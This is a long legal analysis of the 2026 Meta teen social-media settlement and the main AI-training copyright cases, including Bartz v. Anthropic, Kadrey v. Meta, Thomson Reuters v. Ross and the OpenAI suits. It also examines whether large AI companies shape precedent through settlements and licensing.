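On 18 August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California. They argued that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misled the public and collected young children's data illegally. Meta settled eight days later with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia.

The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas adds more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta (2026) therefore puts the total at about $18 billion. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of that over ten years regardless of what its rivals do. The states had sought penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

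Teenagers will get two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram, and neither app will work for them between midnight and 6 a.m., except for direct messages. Only a parent can lift these limits. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The settlement doesn't resolve the claims of families and school districts, and New Mexico and Florida didn't join it.

Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and pay matching sums. The time limit would then fall to one hour per app, and the night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, also list Snap among the rivals that must accept the restrictions. They explain that a new law imposing equivalent duties on the rivals would count as adoption, as would verifiable voluntary compliance. If a state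 gives another company easier terms for comparable claims, it must give Meta the same terms.

Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join the deal, even though it would pay more if they did. Teenagers who hit Instagram's limit can open TikTok instead, so Meta could lose users if the rules applied only to it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta is trying to push the whole industry towards strict age checks and limits on teenagers' use, and might succeed. He doesn't expect the deal to stop the other lawsuits.

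Galanter's repeat player seeks a favorable rule by winning in court. Meta instead helped write its own rules in a deal, in more detail than any jury could have supplied, and no court decided whether the law required them. But Meta was hardly in control, because a trial was under way and the possible penalties were so large. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal after questioning the lawyers about its details, though on 28 August Fortune (2026) still described it as awaiting her approval.

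### What the appeals could still change

Judge Kuhl's June ruling refusing to overturn the K.G.M. verdict has more legal weight than the verdict itself, because a jury's verdict isn't precedent. Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she concluded neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars claims about addictive design. She handles the thousands of cases in the Los Angeles proceeding, so her view will govern them unless a higher court disagrees.

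Meta and Google both appealed in July, which they couldn't have done if they had won. Nall thinks Meta's refusal to settle with R.K.C. fits a broader effort to get appeals courts to rule on Section 230 and free speech. $4.2 million is little for Meta to pay for an appeal that could end thousands of claims. But a defence verdict would have lowered the value of every other claim at once, so this doesn't mean Meta wanted to lose.

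If the California Court of Appeal held in a published opinion that Section 230 covers features such as endless scrolling, trial judges throughout the state would have to follow it, and most of the Los Angeles cases might fail. Federal judges could still disagree, because a state court can't bind them on the meaning of a federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court could settle the question for everyone. A published decision for K.G.M. would make it much harder for companies to end similar California cases before trial, including some about chatbots. The Court of Appeal could also order a new trial because of a mistake over evidence, or uphold the verdict in an unpublished opinion, which lawyers in other California cases generally can't cite.

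The parties could still settle before any of this happens, but a California appeals court can cancel a judgment at their request only if that is unlikely to harm the public or people outside the case. The court must also find that the parties' reasons outweigh the damage to public trust and the risk of discouraging earlier settlements. Meta and Google would find it hard to meet that test because thousands of similar claims are waiting.

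## Who is shaping copyright law on AI training?

The first American appeals court decision on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which involved no large AI company as a party. Only trial judges had ruled on the question before then, and the most expensive of their cases was *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three writers sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

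In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying by Anthropic. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use, since Anthropic used them to train the model to write something different. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he didn't have to consider the most obvious kind of harm. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought. But he held that it was not fair use to keep pirated copies in a permanent "central library", which included books Anthropic might never train on. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) singled out the ruling, among dozens of pending AI copyright suits, for its "somewhat nuanced path".

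At this point, Anthropic had lost only to the three authors. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each author had sued over two books, Anthropic would have owed at most $900,000.

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class of copyright owners with registered books in two of the pirate collections. The final list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic would have owed between about $362 million and $72 billion if it lost on all of them. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion that March. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions, presumably based on the 7 million files before the lawyers removed duplicates and unregistered books.

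Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the class certification immediately. In late August, before the court ruled on that request, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is roughly four times the minimum statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, the authors gave up their past claims over the listed books, including claims about training, but kept any claims over Claude's output.

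Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Claims Journal reports that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, but she thought they hadn't made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards" of a trial. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million, or 12.5% of the settlement, and she awarded them just over $101 million, or less than 7%.

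### What the Anthropic settlement left undecided

Without the settlement, the Ninth Circuit might have decided whether training on books is fair use and whether it matters that the books were pirated. It might also have decided whether one lawsuit can represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of books, and whether the Constitution allows statutory damages on that scale.

Anthropic gained most from the lack of an answer on training. The three authors could have appealed Alsup's training ruling once the case ended, and the Ninth Circuit might have reversed it, but they gave up that chance when they settled. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, says the ruling "remains the law today". She overstates its force, since no other judge has to follow the ruling, but nobody in the case can now get it reversed.

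The authors also kept two favourable rulings that the Ninth Circuit never reviewed, on piracy and on class certification, and other plaintiffs can cite both. The piracy ruling matters less to AI companies' future business, because they have to keep training but can do it without pirate sites. If buying and scanning a second-hand copy cost $20 in total, Anthropic could have bought and scanned all 482,460 books for under $10 million.

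A company trying to shape the law would have wanted this result, but fear of the damages explains the settlement just as well. Anthropic faced a December trial that could have bankrupted it, so it had good reason to pay even if nobody ever sued it again. It also tried to appeal the class certification before settling, which suggests it would rather have kept fighting with less money at stake.

The settlement may only have delayed an appeal. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately. Any of them could take the training question to the Ninth Circuit, although Anthropic can offer to settle with them too.

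### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, but his opinion was much more useful to later plaintiffs than to Meta.

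The authors had made two main arguments about harm. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but their own expert couldn't get it to produce more than about 50 words of any book. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria thought this second argument was circular, because authors lose such fees only if the law already entitles them to charge for training.

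Chhabria then described the argument he thought the thirteen authors should have made. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and people use it to publish hundreds of new ones every week. None copies an existing novel, but readers have limited money and time, so human novelists sell fewer books. Chhabria called this market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair use defence. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view the month before. Meta won because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no useful evidence of it.

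He stressed that his ruling didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful. He added that it affected only the thirteen authors who sued, because they hadn't brought a class action. He also criticised Alsup for comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, since a child can't produce countless competing books.

In Albiston's family leave cases, employers could lose most disputes and still end up with favourable precedents. Meta, by contrast, won its case, but Judge Chhabria used the opinion to explain what future plaintiffs should argue. Under the theory of selective settlement, a weak record like the one Meta faced is the kind a defendant should litigate, but Meta couldn't control what the judge wrote about stronger ones. Although his discussion of market dilution is not binding and he didn't need it to decide the case, any lawyer preparing a new suit now knows to hire an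 economist to provide evidence of dilution.

The authors could appeal only after the whole case ended, and their claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them was still open. If they do appeal, the Ninth Circuit will have to judge the training question on the same thin record.

### How a defunct startup reached the Third Circuit

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to look up court decisions. Judges' opinions are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries that each state one legal point and link to the passage where the judge made it. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters.

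Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask a question in plain English and get relevant passages from court opinions. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request for a licence to train on Westlaw.

Ross instead hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. If a headnote said that a landlord must repair a staircase it controls, a LegalEase writer could turn this into the question "Must a landlord repair a staircase it controls?" The writer would then attach four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. From these examples, Ross's program learned which passages answered which kinds of question.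 The program never showed users a headnote or wrote text of its own.

Thomson Reuters sued in Delaware in 2020. Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but kept defending the case. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge, first ruled in 2023. He left most of the dispute to a jury, including whether the copying was fair use. Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* presented this as the first ruling on training a generative AI model, although Ross's program didn't generate anything. Solow-Niederman worried about this kind of confusion.

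Bibas then postponed the trial and asked both sides to argue the legal questions again. In February 2025 he revised his earlier ruling and decided most of the case for Thomson Reuters without a jury, in an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. In 2023 he had thought a jury might see Ross's copying as a harmless intermediate step, like copying a program's code to make compatible software. By 2025 he thought the cases allowing that kind of software copying applied only where the copying was necessary, and that Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor.

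He had also changed his mind about whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright. He reasoned that a sculptor can copyright a sculpture, though not the block of marble it came from, by choosing what to cut away. An editor who picks a few points out of a long opinion makes a similar choice.

Bibas stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas's distinction between generative AI and other kinds. It isn't clear which kind the distinction favours. A chatbot's output may compete with the books it learned from, while Ross's users saw only public court opinions. But a chatbot also does many things that have little to do with any one book, while Ross's program did one job that Westlaw already did.

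Ross would normally have had to wait until the case ended to appeal. But both parties asked for an early appeal, and Bibas agreed that the questions of originality and fair use were "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

### What the Third Circuit decided

Ross's arguments on appeal went well beyond legal databases. It told the Third Circuit that its work had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice (Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025)). In March 2026 it cited Anthropic's filings in a dispute with the Defense Department as evidence that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). It also pointed the judges to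 a Justice Department statement on AI, which Thomson Reuters said didn't support the defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

Ross had some reason for optimism. In April 2026 the same court, the Third Circuit, had ruled for UpCodes, a company that puts building codes online. A standards organisation had asked for an order against UpCodes for copying its technical standards. The court refused and considered the copying transformative, meaning it gave the material a new purpose. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, called the ruling a welcome precedent for the AI industry but doubted it would transfer easily to AI.

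The three judges who heard Ross's appeal ruled unanimously for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the headnotes were original because editors had to choose which points to summarise and how to phrase them. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. Bibas had found that, for each one, the training question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the wording of the judicial opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

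The most important part of the fair use ruling concerned purpose. Ross argued that Westlaw showed headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross only used them to train a program. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But she reasoned that Ross's program, like Westlaw, helped lawyers find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best".

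*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the rest of her reasoning. Google Books had a different purpose from the books it copied and could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. In the software cases, companies had to copy code to make their products work, but Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. It used the headnotes because they were quicker, and she wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

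The second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third, the amount copied, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000. Bibas had counted this factor in Ross's favour because Ross's users never saw the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves counted it against Ross because each headnote was a complete work and Ross hadn't needed any of them. The fourth factor, market harm, also went against Ross because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

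Ross's behaviour didn't help its case. In a footnote, the court described how Ross tried to use an investor's Westlaw login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer to enquire about an account, and another used a student account. Ross had also advertised itself directly against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

### How far the Ross decision reaches

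The court stated that Ross's product was not generative AI. FSU College of Law (2026) lists other differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including the low creativity of the headnotes and the more direct competition between the two products. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nevertheless reports that copyright lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

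Two advocacy groups with similar names disagree about the Third Circuit's decision. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to reach as many people as possible, thinks the judges got it wrong. Its main objection, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), concerns merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. There may be few accurate ways to summarise a legal point in one sentence, so copyright in the summary could give Thomson Reuters some control over the point itself.

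The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the result. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to matter well beyond legal search. AI companies often argue that training is a new purpose because a model learns patterns from a work instead of displaying it. If a court considers the purpose of the finished product instead, the companies will have to defend each product separately.

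The Ross decision could help some copyright owners much more than others. A chatbot that summarises today's news does something close to what a newspaper does, so a publisher could argue that both have the same purpose. A novelist would find it harder to show that a general chatbot is a substitute for her novel. The court's emphasis on whether the copying was necessary could even help AI companies. Ross had ten million free opinions to work from, but OpenAI can argue that there is no free substitute for most modern writing. Copyright owners will reply that OpenAI could buy licences.

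The decision binds federal trial judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the big AI cases are in California and New York. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so a publisher that wants to rely on the decision could probably sue either of them there. The company could then ask a judge to move the case, as AOL did when Zeran sued it.

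In October, Ross asked for until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters didn't object (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*, 2026). Ross has since filed its petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. If this one fails, Ross can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the large AI companies would then have to decide whether they wanted the first Supreme Court ruling on AI training to rest on the facts of Ross's case.

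### Did anyone choose the first precedent?

The Ross case is strong evidence against the idea that large AI companies choose which cases make the law. They couldn't settle it or control whether Ross appealed. A large company with Ross's facts would probably have paid Thomson Reuters years earlier. Ross no longer had a business to protect, so it had little reason to care whether a loss would hurt OpenAI. Galanter thought a one-shotter like this could frighten its opponents, but it can be just as dangerous to others on its own side.

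Thomson Reuters behaved much more like the repeat player in Galanter's theory. It sells access to millions of headnotes and can expect other AI developers to want them. It continued the lawsuit for five years after Ross closed, though it presumably had little hope of collecting much money. Bibas had already ruled in its favor when it joined Ross in asking for an early appeal, and that appeal turned a ruling that bound nobody else into a precedent. A company angry about Ross's conduct might have done the same, but a wish to establish a legal rule explains the early appeal better.

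Large law firms acted for both sides, so Ross wasn't badly represented. Its weakness, like Napster's, was the facts of its case. A small company that needs a lot of data quickly may be more likely to obtain it carelessly, and a large plaintiff can choose to sue that company first. If this keeps happening, the early appellate law on AI training could come mainly from cases against the industry's least careful companies.

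### The New York Times and authors against OpenAI

The cases before Judge Stein in Manhattan will probably produce a more important ruling, because they concern the most widely used chatbot and the evidence is much better. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 after licensing talks failed. Its complaint included about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles nearly verbatim. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had no such evidence. OpenAI replied that the Times had used misleading prompts to get these passages and that ordinary users don't behave that way.

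The plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT's records to find out what ordinary users do. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The Times spent $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024 alone, more than most authors could afford.

Both sides' requests for summary judgment were still before Stein in November 2026. OpenAI appears to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, since the Copyright Alliance (2026) calls this reliance "misplaced" in a brief filed against it. The Copyright Alliance also argues that a market in licences for AI training already exists, that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision undermines older fair use rulings, and that knowingly using pirated material should count heavily against a company. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, but a competitor can cite the favourable part of the ruling without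 paying anything.

The plaintiffs also allege different harms. News publishers can argue that people read ChatGPT's summaries of articles instead of visiting the publishers' websites. Novelists may have to rely on Chhabria's dilution argument, which Stein doesn't have to accept. He could therefore decide that training on news is unlawful while training on fiction is fair use, or send part of the question to a jury.

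OpenAI would struggle to prevent a ruling by settling, because it would have to reach agreements with the Times, several other news publishers and a proposed class of authors who know that Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book. The Times also has a stake in the precedent, since it sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025. When both sides value the precedent, even a small disagreement about the odds of winning could keep them from settling.

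Whoever loses will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, whose ruling is hard to predict because it ruled for Google Books but later against the Internet Archive. If OpenAI won before Stein and then settled during the appeal, it would keep a favourable opinion and avoid the risk of a reversal, much as Anthropic did.

### The record companies, Suno and Udio

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which sell AI programs that turn a short description into a finished song. The record companies alleged that Suno and Udio had copied huge numbers of recordings to train these programs. Suno said that its training data included essentially all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet, but it called this fair use.

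Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month. The settlements came with licences for new services. Udio agreed that songs made on its licensed service would stay on its platform. It soon stopped existing users from downloading their songs, which angered many of them. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio.

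No judge had decided whether training on recordings was fair use when the companies made these deals. The repeat players here were mostly the plaintiffs, the major labels, as they had been against Napster. The labels could have held out for a ruling but took payment and control over the new services. A licence may have been worth more to them than the chance of a favourable precedent, and they could still win one in the two lawsuits they kept going. The AI companies also had reason to settle, since the major labels own most of the popular recordings they needed.

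### Getty and GEMA in Europe

A settlement in San Francisco doesn't end a lawsuit in London or Munich unless the same parties agree to settle that one too. Courts in London and Munich ruled on generative AI within a week in November 2025, and neither applied American fair use. Britain's exceptions to copyright are narrower, and the European Union allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out.

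Getty Images sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States. During the London trial, Getty dropped its main claim because it couldn't show that Stability had trained its image generator in Britain. A company can therefore avoid a ruling without settling. If it trains its models in a country with favourable law, it may never have to defend the training elsewhere.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November because the model didn't store any of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over images that contained versions of its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

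A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for about 100,000 German songwriters and composers. GEMA based its case on the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost exactly in reply to simple requests. The judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. They thought the exception for data mining covered the analysis of texts but not their permanent storage in a model. They also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that the users were to blame.

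The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The London judge heard that Stability's model stored no pictures, while the Munich judges saw ChatGPT reproduce whole verses. The German decision doesn't bind other courts, and OpenAI could appeal. But GEMA enforces the rights of thousands of songwriters, so it could pick nine songs that made memorisation easy to prove, and it had reason to want a ruling more than a payment for those nine.

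The Munich ruling also creates a practical problem for companies that rely on secrecy or selective settlement in the United States. American plaintiffs can't cite it as binding law, but they can repeat GEMA's tests on their own songs and books. And if a company has to remove memorised lyrics from a model for German users, it will find it harder to convince an American judge that this can't be done.

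### Which cases have produced a rule?

| Case | Litigants | Outcome | Did a rule result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Authors against a large AI company | Training was fair use but the pirated library was not; $1.5 billion settlement | Persuasive trial rulings only; the settlement prevented an appeal |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Thirteen authors against a large AI company | Meta won on training | A narrow trial ruling, with a market dilution argument for later plaintiffs |
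| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | A large publisher against a defunct startup | Thomson Reuters won on the 2,243 headnotes | Yes, binding in the Third Circuit; Ross has asked for a rehearing |
| *New York Times* and authors' cases against OpenAI | News publishers and authors against a large AI company and Microsoft | Summary judgment requests pending in November 2026 | Not yet |
| Record companies against Udio | Three major labels against a startup | Universal and Warner settled in 2025 | None from the settlements |
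| Record companies against Suno | Three major labels against a startup | Warner settled in 2025 | None from the settlement |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | A large picture agency against an AI company | Stability won on copyright; Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim | Yes, an English High Court ruling, with permission to appeal |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | A royalty collection society against a large AI company | GEMA won over nine songs | A German regional court ruling, persuasive only |

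## Can a large AI company gain by paying when it might have won?

OpenAI argues in a Manhattan court that it may train on news articles without permission. It has also agreed to pay the Associated Press, News Corp, the Financial Times and other publishers that hadn't sued it. These deals could weaken its defence, because a judge may wonder why a company pays for something it says it can lawfully use for free.

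Lemley and Noti-Victor, both law professors, suggest in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (2025) that a company can gain from a bad rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. The company agrees to a demand for payment that it could probably defeat in court. Judges, regulators and other companies then come to treat payment as normal, and everyone in the industry has to pay. The company loses money too, but smaller competitors can't afford to pay, so it keeps more of the market. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this anticompetitive acquiescence, a term that covers licences bought without a lawsuit as well as settlements.

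### A buried thesis and an inflated royalty

Their patent example doesn't involve AI. A patent is valid only if the invention was new, and courts have treated a single thesis in a German library as enough to invalidate one. If a company accused of infringement finds such a thesis and uses it to prove the patent invalid in court, the owner can't enforce the patent against anyone, so the company's competitors benefit from a search they didn't pay for. If the company instead shows the owner the thesis privately, it can settle for very little, while its competitors must still pay royalties or find the thesis themselves.

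Lemley and Noti-Victor say companies often pay to settle cases they might have won, but the settlements are secret, and the claim rests mainly on Lemley's thirty years as a patent litigator. They also cite Jeremy Bock's finding that judges granted 78.5% of requests to cancel patent rulings after a settlement. This shows that companies can erase a ruling that would have helped their competitors, but the winner may have agreed only because the loser paid.

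Lemley and Noti-Victor's best evidence of motive comes from internet radio. Around 2002 a federal panel had to set a royalty at the level a willing buyer and seller would agree on. It rejected most of the record industry's existing deals as attempts to influence the rate, and relied on one with Yahoo!. Mark Cuban, who had worked on that deal, later said the deal "was designed so that there would be less competition". Small stations could survive only if the royalty was a percentage of their revenue, and the panel's rate was so hard on them that Congress intervened. Lemley and Noti-Victor have no comparable admission from an AI company.

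### How a licence can weaken a fair use defence

Under the fourth fair use factor, courts usually ask whether the copying reduces sales of the original. Lost sales are hard to prove against an AI company whose model rarely reproduces the works it was trained on. But some courts also count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals. Publishers had set up an organisation that sold photocopying licences, and the court counted the lost fees as market harm. Lemley and Noti-Victor expect copyright owners to use AI licences in the same way. Each licence that OpenAI buys from a newspaper makes it easier for the next newspaper to argue that a licensing market exists.

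Judge Chhabria called this reasoning circular in *Kadrey*. Suppose a startup trains on 1,000 articles and the publisher says it would have charged $5 for each. The publisher lost $5,000 only if the training wasn't fair use, because otherwise the startup owed it nothing. The court has to decide whether the training was fair before it knows whether there was a loss, so it can't use the loss to decide. Licences can still be relevant in a less circular way, because they show that owners and AI companies can agree on terms. This weakens any argument that companies must copy without permission because negotiation is impractical.

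The circularity can also make the law stricter without anyone planning it. Lemley and Noti-Victor cite a 2007 article by James Gibson about cautious companies that buy licences they may not need. Courts then treat these purchases as evidence that other companies need licences too.

Judges have disagreed about lost licence fees in the AI cases. Judge Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, and in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market in training licences. More licences wouldn't have answered either objection, so the judges' reasons don't fit very well with Lemley and Noti-Victor's claim that the AI companies won the first two fair use rulings partly because no licensing market existed when the lawsuits began.

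In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data and faulted Ross for failing to show that no such market could exist, as Skadden reports. On appeal, Ross said it was the only company that had used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had paid another company for training material after failing to get a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. But Ross was also building a substitute for Westlaw, which would have counted as market harm even if nobody had ever licensed training data.

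Judge Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, whose decisions differ on how much a licensing market counts against fair use. After *Texaco*, it held in 2006 that a publisher could reproduce concert posters in a book about the Grateful Dead, reasoning that a copyright owner can't block transformative uses by selling licences for them. In the Google Books case, it found fair use even though the failed settlement had suggested that authors and publishers would license scanning. OpenAI's licences should therefore matter little if Stein considers training highly transformative, and much more if he thinks ChatGPT serves the same purpose as a newspaper. Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to treat training as transformative and give the licences little weight. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI, which would benefit from that approach.

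### The case for settlements that create a market

Lou (2026), in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, thinks settlements are useful as evidence of a market. Hundreds of thousands of people own the rights to the books an AI company copies. Few have enough at stake to sue alone, and the company can't negotiate with each of them. A settlement on behalf of all of them, like the one in *Bartz*, solves both problems and produces a public price of about $3,000 a book.

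Lou calls this "procedural market-making". The price helps later plaintiffs argue that licensing is practical and that AI companies customarily pay, much as photocopying licences helped the publishers in *Texaco*. Lou thinks authors had a reason to settle beyond the payment itself, because the settlement could support future licence income. Lou wants Chinese courts to allow similar settlements, which would cover every copyright owner who doesn't opt out.

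Lemley and Noti-Victor see the same effect as a danger, and so does the law professor Dennis Crouch. In *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* (2025), he wants authors to be paid but fears that large upfront payments will favour established companies over startups.

The *Bartz* settlement is weaker evidence of a market than Lou suggests. Anthropic was paying mainly for its pirated copies, so the price is a poor measure of what it would have paid for permission to train. Some judges in patent cases refuse to treat licences signed under threat of a lawsuit as a guide to price. Federal evidence rules also restrict using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid. OpenAI's deals with newspapers that hadn't sued it are better evidence, although they often cover more than training.

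### When would paying be worth it?

Suppose the licences an AI company needs cost $100 million a year. That would be 1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion and 200% for a startup with $50 million. Kristelia García, another law professor, thinks startups are already being left out because only the largest companies can afford good data.

The large company must still gain enough to justify the expense. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning the right to train for free and would have to buy the same licences if it lost. Leaving aside legal costs and damages, paying instead of litigating costs it an average of $60 million a year. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, it needs $300 million in new sales to break even. Taking every customer from this startup would add only $50 million in sales. But if the lack of competition let the company raise its prices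 by 0.6% without losing customers, it would recover the $60 million. Paying therefore makes sense mainly if the company expects startups to grow or to hold its prices down.

How the price is set matters as much as how high it is. If the publishers charged 1% of revenue, the large company would still pay $100 million, but the startup would pay only $500,000. A licensing norm excludes small companies when the price is a large fixed sum, or when it rises with the amount of data used and every company needs a similar amount of data.

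The strategy is also dangerous for a company that has already trained on unlicensed work. If pending lawsuits could cost it $20 billion, and its new licences raised its chance of losing by one percentage point, its expected losses would rise by $200 million. Lemley and Noti-Victor reply that large companies can afford to pay for past copying, but they also describe the lawsuits as an existential threat. Acquiescence would be safer for a company that had first settled most of the old claims against it.

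### Would anyone sue the startup?

In July 2026 Shishene Jing, who had investigated the AI industry at the Federal Trade Commission, replied that a licensing norm would rarely hurt startups. The norm affects a startup only if someone sues, wins and collects the money. Suing four engineers over training data costs about as much as suing a $100 billion company, but the engineers will probably go bankrupt before they pay anything. A newspaper would also get worse publicity from suing them. Jing points out that nearly all the defendants in the major AI copyright suits are well funded. She sees the same pattern in patent litigation, where companies that own patents but make nothing tend to sue firms with plenty of cash.

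Jing accepts that investors might avoid a startup that could be sued, but thinks they will worry less once they realise that copyright owners leave poor companies alone. She also expects any ruling on the licensing market to come from a case against a large company, because nobody would want to set an important precedent against a company that had folded during the lawsuit.

Thomson Reuters did almost exactly that when it kept suing Ross. Jing's calculation includes the money a plaintiff can collect but underweights what a repeat player can gain from precedent.

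Thomson Reuters also had a reason to sue that most newspapers lack. It accused Ross of marketing a cheaper, direct replacement for Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. Ross's closure therefore benefited Thomson Reuters years before any ruling did. A newspaper would gain much less from closing a small company that makes general chatbots. Jing may be right about most startups, but not about those that compete with the owners of their training data. One lawsuit can't show how common such cases are, and a list of lawsuits omits startups that gave up after a threatening letter or never found investors.

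A startup may also be poor only for a while. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so a publisher can ignore a startup that trains its model in 2026, then sue it in 2028 if it has become rich. The startup would then face the licensing norm just as it began to threaten its larger competitors. Jing herself expects small companies to face more claims if copyright owners form collective organisations that can send standard demands cheaply.

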